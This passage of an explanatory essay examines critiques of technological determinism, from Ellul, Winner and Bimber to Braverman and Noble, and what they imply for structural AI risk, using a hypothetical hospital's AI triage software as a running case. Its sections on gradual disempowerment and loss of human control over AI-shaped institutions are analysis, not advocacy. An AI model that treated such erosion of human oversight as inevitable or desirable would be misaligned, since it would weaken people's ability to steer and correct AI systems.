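# Critiques of technological determinism and what they imply for structural AI risk

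## What technological determinism means and why it is raised against AI risk arguments

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how society changes. Most scholars who study the idea think it is wrong, and many of them work in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make, use and govern science and technology. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that STS has "conclusively rejected" determinism and that the term is now used mostly as a criticism. The best-known writers accused of it are Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, who between 1954 and 1977 described modern technology as out of human control. In the 2020s, critics have made the same charge against newer arguments that the spread of AI could erode people's control over their economies and governments even if nobody intends this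 and no machine malfunctions.

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. In a hospital's emergency department, a nurse does triage, sorting arriving patients by urgency. Two rival hospitals in the same city have bought AI software that recommends an urgency level based on each patient's symptoms and records, and both now advertise shorter waits. The hospital's director buys the software too, and when the nurses ask why, says there was no choice. Real directors hear a similar message from their own trade body. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* describes predictive AI as increasingly "table stakes", meaning the minimum needed to compete, and warns of rising competitive pressure.

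### Path, influence and steering

The director's answer could be true or false in more than one way, because people use "determinism" for three separate questions. The first is whether technology follows its own path, so that AI triage had to come, given the state of computing, whoever was in charge. The second is whether technology shapes society, which here means whether the software changes how nurses work, whom the hospital hires and who waits longest. The third is whether anyone can steer technology, which here means whether the director, the city or the government could have refused the software or demanded a different one.

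Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, someone can believe that AI triage exists only because particular firms and investors wanted it, that it changes nursing deeply, and that no single hospital can now realistically refuse it. Someone else can believe that inventions arrive in a nearly fixed order but that governments still decide which of them a hospital may use.

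Common definitions blur the distinction between claims about influence and claims about steering. Winner's 1986 definition, which Garlock quotes in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, combines the two. It holds that innovation is the basic cause of social change and that people have "little choice other than to sit back and watch this ineluctable process unfold". Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, describes determinism in *Down with AI doom* (2026) as the idea that "technology arrives and then society adapts to it", which is mainly a claim about influence. In the strong version that Jedlička (2026) describes in *Why do we need social singularity?*, technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. In the weak version, society pushes back, but technical momentum still matters most.

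A still milder position, soft determinism, is explained in Webster's (2017) *Questioning Technological Determinism through Empirical Research* as the view that technology drives social change, but as one influence among economic, political and cultural ones. Hardly anyone disputes this, so an accusation of determinism is a serious objection only to someone who holds a stronger view.

### Bimber's three meanings

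The political scientist Bruce Bimber tried to clear up the confusion over the term "technological determinism" in a chapter of the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (MIT Press, 1994). He found that writers used the term for three different claims, which Webster sets out in some detail.

Bimber called the first claim "nomological", or law-like. It holds that each technical development leads inevitably to the next, in accordance with the laws of nature, and that social change follows regardless of the social setting. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the collection, gives the economist Robert Heilbroner's contribution as the typical example. Heilbroner argued that the steam mill had to follow the hand mill as the next stage on a single path of technical advance. A law-like determinist would take the director's answer literally. On this view,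 AI triage was bound to reach every emergency department once hospitals had electronic records and engineers had software that could find patterns in them. If the director and the whole board were sacked, the same software would still arrive at the front desk within a year or two.

On the normative account, which Bimber thought was the most common, people who make and use technology come to judge it only by efficiency and output, and lose touch with wider ethical standards and any duty to answer to society. Technology then dominates in the sense that people consider nothing else. The director compares minutes per patient, and nobody asks whether patients should know that software ranked them.

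The third claim, about unintended consequences, is that technology looks partly independent of people because even careful and responsible people set off effects that they did not foresee and cannot control. Suppose that five years on, the system goes down one night and the hospital discovers that its younger nurses cannot sort patients unaided. They have never done it, although nobody decided that they should not learn.

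Bimber argued that only the law-like account deserves the name "technological determinism" if both words are read literally. "Determinism" requires that only one outcome could follow from the prior conditions and the laws in force. "Technological" requires that technology itself be the cause. The normative account fails because its cause is a set of attitudes, which people hold and might give up. The unintended consequences account fails because a result can be unforeseen without being inevitable, and because tax reforms and wars have surprising results too. Bimber then used the long dispute over whether Karl Marx was a technological determinist as a test, and concluded that any theory of history strict enough to qualify would be implausible. Bimber therefore advised dropping the language of determinism from debates about technology's social effects.

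Most historians have taken the same side. MIT Press's description of the volume says that those who look closely at where technologies come from generally find them to be "social products, susceptible to democratic controls". The reviewer at The Frailest Thing notes that the collection leans that way, so agreement within it is weak evidence.

Webster accepts that Bimber may be technically right but thinks the argument begs the question of whether technology could have any autonomy. Webster also points to other writers who argue that attitudes matter whatever the true causes are, because people who believe they must follow technology will follow it. In Webster's own interviews and questionnaires with 31 technology directors and specialists in Virginia school districts, the theme with the greatest explanatory weight was "Keep up with technology (or be left behind)". Webster reads this as a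 determinist assumption. But the study records what these people thought, not whether a district that ignored the advice would in fact have been left behind. Interviews alone cannot distinguish a superstition about technology from an accurate report of pressure from neighbouring districts, and much of the later dispute over AI is about how to tell the two apart.

### The hospital as a constructivist sees it

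Social constructivism is the view that social groups and their disputes determine which designs succeed and what those designs mean. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the classic version in 1984, and *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology* (2025) applies their approach to conversational AI. Two of their terms recur in the literature. A "relevant social group" is a set of people who attach the same meaning to an artefact. "Interpretative flexibility" means that different groups attach different meanings to the same artefact, so it can develop in several directions.

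To a constructivist, AI triage was still unfinished when it arrived at the hospital, and each group saw it differently. The director saw a shorter queue, the software firm saw a customer it could name in sales pitches, and the nurses saw a second opinion that they would have to answer for. The nurses' worry is realistic, since *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* describes nurses having to decide whether to rely on the software or override it while they remain accountable for the final decision. What AI triage becomes at this hospital depends on how these groups settle their differences, for instance over who may overrule a recommendation and whether anyone counts how often that happens.

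Experience in real emergency departments gives this reading some support, because the same kind of product had different effects in different places. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that AI recommendations matched expert nurses' judgement in 76% to 92% of cases in Canadian and Australian studies, and that one Chinese department cut its average triage time by 23%. In research from Lebanon, however, the systems reached acceptable accuracy only after extensive adaptation to local diseases, patients' languages and the way they presented their illnesses. The review is weaker evidence on whether a hospital can do without such a product, because it draws on places that had already decided to try one.

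The director's answer may also be an example of what constructivists call reification, which is treating a set of human relations or activities as if it were a thing with powers of its own. Daniel Chandler, in an online text at Aberystwyth University, translates "to reify" as to "thingify". "AI is transforming emergency care" is a reifying sentence because it leaves out the firm that wrote the software, the director who signed the contract and the regulator that let it through. Not everyone regards reification as simply an error, though. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, traces the concept back to Marx and Max Weber and holds that it captures something distinctive about modern societies. People can face arrangements of their own making as if these were fixed, and someone who says so is describing those arrangements correctly.

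Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger held another position, substantivism, which says that modern technology carries its own values and imposes them on society. A substantivist would expect the staff to start treating patients as risk scores once the software was in use, regardless of who bought it or why. Substantivism is a claim about the values that come with a technology when people adopt it, and it does not require inventions to follow a fixed order.

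### Accident, misuse and structure

Structural AI risk is harm from how AI changes incentives and institutions, as distinct from accident or deliberate misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) drew the distinction in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts at the time classed nearly all AI risks as accidents or misuse. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way that nobody intended. At the hospital, for example, triage software might rank a patient with a heart attack as able to wait. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* cites one study with an 8.9% rate of undertriage, which means placing patients in a less urgent class than they need. It would be misuse if a manager set the software to push uninsured patients down the queue.

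Zwetsloot and Dafoe complain that both descriptions look only at "the last step in a causal chain". Someone with a structural perspective goes further back and asks why the hospital switched the software on before testing it on its own patients. Two rivals already had it, and the hospital would have lost patients to them during six months of testing. The rivals had cut their own testing short for the same reason. Nobody involved had bad motives, and the software may perform just as its makers said it would, yet emergency care across the city has become more dangerous.

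The two authors offer two real cases of the same pattern. The first is the outbreak of the First World War. On one reading, which historians still dispute, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways worked as designed but forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring on a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. The second is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors'. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

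One way to distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents is to ask whether the harm would go away if one person behaved differently. With misuse or an accident it often would, since a manager with better motives or a more careful engineer would have prevented it. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same. A more cautious director at the hospital would either buy the software a little later or lose patients to competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

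Other arguments about AI have the same structure. Dafoe proposed in 2015 that military and economic competition selects for societies that adopt powerful technologies, and later writers describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which human influence erodes as AI replaces human participation. Whether all of these arguments are determinist depends on the details, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe's version is not determinist in Bimber's sense. They ask how existing institutions affect AI as well as how AI affects institutions, so they don't treat technology as the sole cause. They also don't think the outcome is fixed. They recommend shared norms and regulation, and cite the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as cases in which governments held off the destabilising effects of a technology, at least for a while.

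### The objection

The charge of determinism is therefore wrong if the term is taken strictly, but the complaint behind it doesn't depend on the term. Stories of this kind describe a process as the actor and leave out the people who make the decisions. For example, "Competition forced the hospital to adopt AI" leaves out the director, the board, the sales team and the health ministry that had no rule on testing. If any of those people could have acted differently and changed the result, the story gets the causes wrong and also excuses them from responsibility.

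Some writers on AI risk think the term "structural" itself carries that second implication. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, wrote that it suggests "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". The suspicion long predates the present debate. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, quoted in Chandler's text at Aberystwyth University, observed that even the most senior managers presented themselves as "innocent victims of a technology for which they accept no responsibility". Webster cites later research in which managers used claims of inevitability to protect their decisions from opposition.

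Recent critics of AI discourse share this complaint but direct it at different targets. Devlin writes about the public, who are told that they must adopt AI or fall behind, and objects that determinism "glosses over the human decisions and power structures involved". In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp criticise the assumption that artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities) is coming whatever anyone does. They argue that this assumption turns a guess about the future into a fixed constraint on policy, when it ought to be treated as one outcome that governments may promote or avoid. A structural theorist could accept that technology has no path of its own without weakening the structural argument. Jedlička comes closest to addressing the structural arguments,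 objecting that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

Believing that a technology is inevitable may also help to make it so. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often suggested that nobody could prevent AI's development. Senator Richard Blumenthal drew on the same belief to argue that attempts to pause it were unfeasible. His argument is good evidence of how a legislator reasoned, but weak evidence that a pause would otherwise have had a chance. A senator without that belief might still have thought a pause unfeasible because it lacked votes or because of competition with China.

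Structural theorists can answer the charge that they leave people out. The account of the Uber crash includes people's fears and careers, but the theorists claim that others in the same posts would have done much the same. That is a factual claim and can turn out false. Hospital figures provide a rough check. Healthcare Dive reported that in 2024 only half of critical access hospitals, which are small facilities at least 35 miles from the next hospital, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other American hospitals. This uneven adoption counts against any law-like pattern. But competitive pressure would also produce the gap, because a hospital with no neighbour has nobody to keep up with. Small remote hospitals also tend to be short of money and technical staff, so the figures can't show whether the gap comes from weaker competition or fewer resources.

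Whether there was a choice also depends on who is choosing. If the hospital would have lost its patients by refusing the software, its director had almost no choice. But the three hospitals acting together did have one, and so did a ministry that could require every hospital to test such software on its own patients first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to regulators for this kind of remedy within a country, and say that the biggest obstacle is usually the regulators' own lack of resources and competence. Their critics would ask who is responsible for that lack.

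## Technology described as out of control, 1954 to 1977

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, gave the most uncompromising account of technology as out of control. His main book, published in 1954 and in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*, argued that modern technology had become autonomous, meaning that it followed its own course whatever people wanted from it. Winner (1977) took up this idea in *Autonomous Technology* and asked how much of it could be true. Critics of determinism often name the two men together, although Winner rejected much of what Ellul said.

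### Ellul's argument

Ellul wrote about *la technique*, by which he meant "the totality of methods rationally arrived at" that are as efficient as their period allows, in any field. The term covers filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as engines. According to *Technique and Control*, a book-length account of Ellul's thought, it also covers a habit of mind that puts efficiency before tradition or feeling. At the hypothetical hospital that bought triage software, technique would include the software, the form on which nurses record each decision, and the director's habit of comparing minutes per patient.

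Ellul did not think that technique had always ruled people, which separates him from the law-like determinists. In his account, Greek ideals of balance kept it within limits, as did the medieval Christian demand that any new method be righteous as well as useful. Those limits gave way in the eighteenth century, when Europe had a large stock of inventions, a growing population and an economy flexible enough to absorb new methods. Revolution then broke up the guilds and peasant communes, leaving individuals who turned to technique as the one thing they could rely on. Winner doubts that high ideals ever held technique back much, since Plato was already complaining that Athenian leaders had filled their city with harbours and docks. Winner finds stronger evidence of restraint among medieval guilds that feared disruption. As late as 1578, the council of Nuremberg destroyed a craftsman's lathe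 because he had arranged to sell it to a goldsmith.

Ellul argued that once technique had spread everywhere, the choice of the most efficient method became automatic. People still talked about happiness or justice, but they stopped debating what these required, because they took the ends as known and the means had become so effective. They debated which means worked best instead. Organisations then measured the means, though every measurement leaves something out. Once the results were in, Ellul wrote, the person in charge "can decide only in favor of the technique that gives the maximum efficiency," and a machine could do the same. For example, if a director compares two triage products only on cost and waiting time, and one is better on both, the board has no real choice left to make.

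But somebody drew up the spreadsheet, and a method can win automatically only after people have decided what it should be efficient at. Ellul's claim also looks false as a description of what gets built. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, concede that technological societies produce plenty of inefficient failures, such as the Apple Newton and the Betamax video recorder. They suggest reading Ellul as saying that people now justify technologies by their efficiency, whether or not a given product is efficient. This reading is easier to defend, but it turns the thesis into a claim about attitudes, close to what Bimber called the normative account.

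Techniques also combine. The internal combustion engine made the car and the submarine possible, and each of those led to other inventions. Separate electricity networks are expensive and awkward to run, so engineers everywhere want to connect them. Techniques also create problems, which people usually address with more techniques. Car traffic, for example, causes congestion and pollution that call for more engineering. Ellul concluded that technical progress grows geometrically, with each advance depending mainly on earlier ones. *Technique and Control* gives the present-day example of social media algorithms, which adjust themselves to what users click on and often end up favouring sensational or extreme material. The book treats this as technique running by itself, yet by its own description programmers gave the algorithm the goal of maximising clicks or time on the platform. It also faults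 Ellul for playing down the role of governments and firms. The Allies' need for artillery calculations in the Second World War drove the early development of the computer, and the US Department of Defense built the network from which the internet grew.

### What Ellul left for human choice

Ellul accepted that people make choices. Governments fund one line of research and drop another, and individuals keep what he called an "inner sphere of freedom". He claimed, though, that none of this affects the course of technique as a whole. In his view, people remain necessary, but "literally anyone can do the job", provided he has the training. As evidence, he cited inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber had made the same observation about the telephone. He thought that if Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had not produced it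 in 1876, someone else would have done so within a year or two.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that inventors are replaceable, but it has little bearing on whether a society can refuse an invention once it exists. Hanks and Hanks discuss Japan, whose rulers suppressed firearms for a period while the country was isolated, then resumed arms production in the nineteenth century when foreign powers seemed to threaten it. They take this as a sign that societies can retreat from a technology for a while but tend to return to it. An explanation that fits the case at least as well is that the threat from abroad ended the ban, which might otherwise have lasted.

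Ellul thought voting and shopping offered little way out. In his view, a citizen would need a full and honest file on every technical decision, and few people have the time to read one. Consumers, in Hanks and Hanks's example, can choose among fifty flavours of soda without affecting anything that matters. Hanks and Hanks begin with Bill Gates's 2015 remark that machines might become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades after they had taken over many jobs. As they present Ellul's view, nothing has controlled technology since the technological society began, so Gates was worrying about losing control that was already lost. This makes Ellul's thesis hard to use in an argument about AI, because if people lost control long before anyone built a computer, the thesis gives no reason to think that AI makes their position worse.

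### The charge of mystification

Ellul sometimes wrote as if technique were alive. "Technique has become a reality in itself," he declared, and he called it the judge of what is moral. Such language attracted ridicule. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would "develop a volition of their own" and make servants of their makers, and attributed it to fear and hatred of machinery. Seymour Melman, a critic of Pentagon spending, objected on more practical grounds to the physicist Ralph Lapp's claims about the arms race. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote. Melman feared that people who believed a weapons system controlled them would give up instead of identifying the officials who ran it.

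Winner says criticisms of this sort "make a great deal of sense" and admits that Ellul's prose has an "aura of mystification". He also thinks Ellul meant some of it literally. Ellul followed the sociologist Émile Durkheim in treating society as a reality over and above the people in it, and he believed as a Christian that modern people had come to worship Mammon.

The best defence of Ellul keeps his argument without treating technology as having a spirit of its own. On Winner's reading, Ellul's self-propelling growth needs only three conditions: people everywhere must be willing to seek out and use new techniques, organised groups must be working on them in every technical field, and there must be a stock of existing techniques to recombine. While all three hold, new techniques will keep arriving. This version relies only on things people do, so it escapes the charge of mystification. It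 is also a much weaker claim, because people could stop doing any of these things, and a discovery whose time has come is then only "virtually (though not absolutely) inevitable".

A second objection is that Ellul found individuals insignificant because he had chosen a level of analysis at which they do not appear. Winner raises this himself and proposes checking whether people noticed technique carrying them along, as some should have if Ellul was right. He cites the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who was a prisoner of the Allies in 1945 when he heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg recalled that the captive German scientists discussed whether Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, should feel guilty. Heisenberg thought not, since Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have discovered it a few years later. He said the worst thing was that it had all been "so unavoidable". This is weak support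 for Ellul, because Heisenberg reconstructed the conversation from memory and, having spent 25 years on atomic physics, had a motive to believe that nobody could have prevented the result.

### Mumford and Marcuse

The American historian Lewis Mumford supplied motives that Ellul's account lacked. He contrasted small-scale crafts, which he thought suited democracy, with vast authoritarian systems, which he traced back to ancient Egypt. He called their modern form the "megamachine". Western peoples had abandoned their craft traditions, he wrote, out of greed, pride and hunger for power. In Mumford's account, therefore, people had a choice and made the wrong one. His remedy was to return to the older tradition, but Winner is unconvinced because the world that supported it has vanished.

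The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that so few people object because they come to want what the system supplies, and their own desires keep them compliant. Marxists in this tradition spoke of false needs or false consciousness. Winner thinks "false" is the wrong word, since someone who craves an automatic garage door opener really does crave it. He objects that the people selling the openers largely created the craving.

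### Drift instead of determinism

Winner was a political theorist who had studied at Berkeley during the protests of the 1960s. He calls the idea of self-directing technology "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asks why so many level-headed people had come to believe it. Strict determinism, he says, rests on the hypotheses that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of everything else in it, and that technical change is the most important source of social change. He thinks nobody can prove either, because nobody can separate technology from other possible causes, such as climate, religion and markets. But he is also impatient with scholars who stop once they have refuted determinism, because they still haven't explained how railways and electricity reshaped people's lives.

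Winner finds a better starting point in Karl Marx. Describing early manufacturing, Marx wrote that the division of labour reached its best form through experience, "as it were behind the backs of actors". Winner takes this to mean that people can choose at every step without anyone choosing the result. He uses the example of an oil tanker that breaks up on the rocks. The shipowner Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and designers decided what the ships would look like. But the wreck also resulted from decades of change in ships, companies and maritime law. Winner argues that it makes little sense to say that "we" chose all that, because "when we think back on it, we do not remember having been consulted."

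Winner calls this pattern technological drift. Many technologies, each adopted for some narrow reason, interact in ways that no person or institution foresaw. Lack of foresight is only part of the problem. Anyone could have predicted that cities would get noisier, but nobody limited the noise before it harmed people's health. Winner says that unintended consequences are "not not intended", because planners seldom try to prevent them. Planners expect a new technology to have effects beyond its intended purpose, and they hope those effects will be good. A society that insisted on knowing all the results in advance would have to give up much of what it calls progress. Winner calls the acceptance of unknown results in exchange for progress "a voluntary determinism".

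Drift is a particular problem for democracies that rely on interest groups. In theory, people in such systems know what is good for them and organise to defend it. When technology changes quickly, they may discover an interest only after they have lost, when all they can ask for is compensation. Winner calls this the politics of "barndoor closure". At the hospital, the younger nurses will not campaign for training in unaided triage until the software fails and they need it. The usual proposal in the 1970s was to fund better forecasts and encourage more groups to take part. Winner dismissed this as a patch, partly because social scientists already had findings about technology's effects that nobody knew how to act on.

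### The Skolts and the snowmobile

Winner's fullest example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolts, a Sámi people, in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland. The Skolts lived by herding reindeer, using skis and dog sleds until the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought in the first snowmobile for fishing trips. Herders saw that it would make their work faster and deliberately adopted it.

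With snowmobiles they could complete the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the old winter herding, which had kept people and animals close together. Reindeer that had been tame went wild, and only an organised group of snowmobiles could then round them up. The herds also shrank as fewer calves were born, possibly because the stampedes strained pregnant females. Each family had to find cash to buy a snowmobile and keep it running. Many sold their animals to raise the money and eventually dropped out of herding.

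The losers were mainly people whose skills belonged to the old way of working. Some became unemployed, a condition that had not existed in Skolt society, and others set aside their pride and worked for wages. Those who handled machines and money well did better, and could afford the washing machines, telephones and chain saws that people now felt they needed. A highly egalitarian community became hierarchical "almost overnight", in Winner's words. The herders had chosen a faster way to herd but not the social changes that followed. Winner doubts that "choice" is the right word even for what the families did later, as they adapted to conditions the machines had already created.

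The questions combined under "determinism" have different answers in this case. Nothing about the snowmobile's arrival suggests a fixed path, since it began with one teacher's hobby, but its influence on the Skolts seems to have been enormous. The chance to refuse it came early and passed quickly. Once the reindeer had gone wild, a family that preferred skis would have had trouble catching its own animals. The community as a whole might still have steered the snowmobile's use by limiting how many machines joined a roundup or by sharing their cost, which could have made the outcome less unequal.

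It is less certain how much of the change the snowmobile caused. Winner describes one community and does not compare it with herders who kept their skis, so he cannot say how the Skolts would have fared without snowmobiles as their part of Finland grew more dependent on money. Pelto saw strong evidence that the machine had altered work and household life, but he stressed that differences in people's bodies and temperaments affected how they coped. He found neither a technical nor a cultural explanation adequate.

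### Requirements that follow a choice

Drift concerns effects that nobody planned. Winner uses another term, the technological imperative, for things a technology needs before it will work. Cars need roads, fuel and repair shops, and heart transplants made hearts scarce. The process can reinforce itself, as it did in the industrial revolution, when textile machines needed steam engines, the engines needed coal and iron, and coal and iron needed railways, which used still more of both. Winner insists that this involves nothing occult and compares owning a technology to having a child, because the first decision commits people to a long series of others.

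The imperative is conditional, since it applies only to people who want the result and have settled on the means. Unlike Ellul's thesis, it is therefore compatible with human control. In practice, people can forget the condition. Once households depend on electricity, building another power station no longer looks like a choice, and anyone who opposes it seems foolish or malicious. Poorer countries may even rearrange their institutions to meet the requirements of an industry that has not yet arrived.

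Reverse adaptation, which Winner defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means", goes a step further. American high schools provide a small example. After college entrance tests moved to multiple-choice questions that a computer could mark, pupils practised for the tests and teachers had less reason to assign essays. By the 1970s people were concerned that pupils' writing was getting worse, although nobody had decided that writing was unimportant.

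His larger examples involve big organisations. After the Moon landings, NASA had a huge workforce and no comparable goal, so it proposed space shuttles, asteroid colonies and trips to Mars. The argument for each was that the country should not break up the team. Electricity companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of power while warning the public of an energy crisis. Large firms also captured the commissions meant to regulate them.

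This part of the book is the most vulnerable to Melman's objection. Winner writes that "the system" seeks a mission or discovers a crisis, where he could have written about NASA's administrators and the electricity companies' advertising departments. He explains that by "system" he means people and equipment together, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking", but a critic may then fairly ask which people, and what they stood to gain. He also presents reverse adaptation as a hypothesis that someone could test by working out how much of the American federal budget follows from public goals and how much from the needs of large systems, but he does not try this himself.

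Winner does consider whether putting different people in charge would matter. Lenin had expected capitalist industry to simplify administration until it consisted of "watching, recording and issuing receipts", which any literate worker could do. Specialists and managers would then lose their privileged position. Winner replies that advanced technology usually requires more specialists, and that the revolutionaries ended up meeting the requirements of a system they thought they had destroyed. If he is right, replacing the owners was not enough to escape those requirements. But the Bolsheviks had chosen to build on the most advanced capitalist methods. Winner concludes that no country can have both the output of modern industry and a society without hierarchy. That still leaves a choice between them, though either option requires a major sacrifice.

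### Complexity and the loss of agency

Winner's last argument is that people collectively know more than ever, but each person understands a shrinking share of the things he or she depends on. Computers make this worse by hiding work that clerks used to do in view of each other. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had argued that nobody needs to see the whole, because officials who each look after their own area and make small changes will together produce sensible results. Winner asks what guarantees this, since the same process also produced the modern city, with its confusion and social ills.

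Sometimes even the people in charge have no control, or think they have none. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II had just ordered the German army to mobilise when he heard that Britain might keep France neutral. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the attack in the west. Moltke replied that it could not be done. A single army corps filled 140 trains, its supplies filled as many again, and the timetable had taken a year to prepare. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the same mobilisation to illustrate structural risk. Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who also pointed to evidence that the army could have halted the plan. So the Kaiser, who had no way to check what Moltke said, may have lost control because he believed an expert who told him he had none.

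Complex organisations also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. At his trial in 1961, Adolf Eichmann's defence called him a "small cog" in the system that carried millions of people to their deaths. When the US Army tried Lieutenant William Calley for the massacre at My Lai, his lawyers argued that he was a mere cipher, while his superiors said that they had been too far away to know. Winner observes that people used both closeness to the deed and distance from it as excuses. He accepts neither Eichmann's plea nor Calley's. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered a similar defence based on runaway technology, and Winner calls it "unjustifiable". In the same chapter he worries about computer scientists. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had argued that a programmer might set up a program whose limits he could not understand, and would therefore not deserve full credit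 or responsibility for what it did. Minsky was thinking of programs that played checkers well, but Winner asks who would be responsible for a program that did harm.

### How far the objections reach Winner

Winner repeatedly acknowledges that people make choices about technology, so this usual objection to determinism does little to refute his book. He invites readers to send him a list of technical changes that people truly chose, and promises to reply with a list in agreement. He criticizes Ellul for equating science with technique and for imagining invention as a steady, logical accumulation. He also calls Ellul's prediction that all technical systems would end up under one central state "not a tenable conclusion". He finally describes the modern condition as "somnambulism (rather than determinism)". To refute him, a critic would have to show that somebody chose the overall result, or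 that people knew they had a realistic chance to change it.

Winner suggests a way for people to stop sleepwalking. Although he later attacked social constructivism, in 1977 he already held that different political ideals call for different technologies, and that people could design them. First they would have to find out what the existing ones were doing to them. He proposes "epistemological Luddism", named after the English textile workers who smashed machines, though his method doesn't involve destroying any. A group would agree to disconnect some technology for a time, watch what went wrong, and then decide whether to reconnect it. A hospital could switch off its triage software for a month to learn whether its nurses can still sort patients. Agreement matters because a hospital that did this alone could lose patients to its rivals.

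## Labour histories that traced automation to managers' choices, 1974 to 1984

Winner described drift as change that adds up to results nobody chose. In the same years, historians of work were finding cases in which managers had chosen deliberately. Many took their lead from Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith before he became a publisher. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman argued that employers use machinery to take control of work away from the people who do it. In *Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital Fifty Years On*, Anderson, Ling and Brophy trace labour process theory directly to his influence. The theory concerns how employers use the organisation and machinery of work to control workers, and Feenberg later drew on it in his case for democratic control of technology.

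### The separation of planning from doing

Braverman began with Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". A machinist in Taylor's day started with a drawing and decided for himself how to cut the metal. Taylor counted twelve variables in that decision, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. Over 26 years from 1880, he ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel, and condensed the results into a slide rule. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on the slide rule instead of relying on their own experience.

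Braverman drew three principles from Taylor's work. Managers collect the knowledge that workers have built up, move all the planning into an office, and use their monopoly of knowledge to dictate each step of the job. He called the second principle the separation of conception from execution. It gives employers control over the pace of work, which workers largely set when they plan their own jobs. It also lets employers hire lower-paid workers for the simpler tasks that remain. Taylor admitted this when he wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when "men who are of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

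Machinery can achieve the same thing without a foreman. Braverman's main example was numerical control, in which a coded tape controls a machine tool's movements. He argued that a skilled machinist could both write the program and run the machine, because programming uses knowledge of metal-cutting that machinists already have. Firms instead divided the job among a programmer in an office, a typist who punched the tape for little more than half a machinist's pay, and an operator who watched the machine. One company that answered a University of Michigan survey put the cost of training an operator for conventional machines at about twelve times the cost for numerical control.

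If Braverman was right, the loss of workers' skill is sometimes deliberate. At the hypothetical hospital, younger nurses can no longer sort patients unaided. On the drift explanation, this happened because nobody thought about it. Braverman would ask who gained from it. If the director bought the triage software so that less experienced, cheaper staff could work at the front desk, the loss of skill was planned.

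His best evidence came from James Bright of the Harvard Business School, who did not share his politics. In the 1950s Bright studied thirteen highly automated production systems and found that the skill demanded of operators rose with the first steps of mechanisation, then fell sharply. He was writing for managers and worried that they were asking for more education than the jobs needed. Bright's findings do not show that managers had automated in order to lower skill requirements. Showing that required a study of how people had chosen one machine over another.

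### Two ways to automate a machine tool

David Noble, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), traced the design of automatic machine tools to managers' choices. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) complained that radicals assumed society shapes technology but had produced very little history to show how. He published a longer book on the subject in 1984, which was reissued as *Forces of Production* with a new preface (Noble, 2011).

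Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. They make most of these parts in small batches, so an automatic machine tool has to switch easily between jobs. By the late 1940s engineers knew how to make a machine follow signals stored on a tape. The difficulty was getting the right signals onto the tape.

In one solution, record-playback, a machinist makes the first part by hand while the tape records the machine's movements. The machine then repeats those movements to make identical parts. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated such a system in 1947 and achieved accuracy of a thousandth of an inch. The recording captured even the small adjustments that a good machinist makes without thinking.

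With numerical control, a programmer in an office turns the blueprint into a mathematical description of the part, works out the path of the cutting tool, and breaks this down into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Nobody makes a first part by hand. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, had the idea for numerical control, and engineers at MIT demonstrated the first machine in 1952.

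Noble compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom of 1804, which wove a pattern that someone had worked out on graph paper and punched into cards. Record-playback was more like the later player pianos, whose rolls recorded an actual performance. Noble acknowledges that GE's engineers were not on the machinists' side, since they expected a few skilled people to make tapes that unskilled operators could run. But a machinist would still have had to record each new part, and a union could have bargained over that work.

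### Who paid

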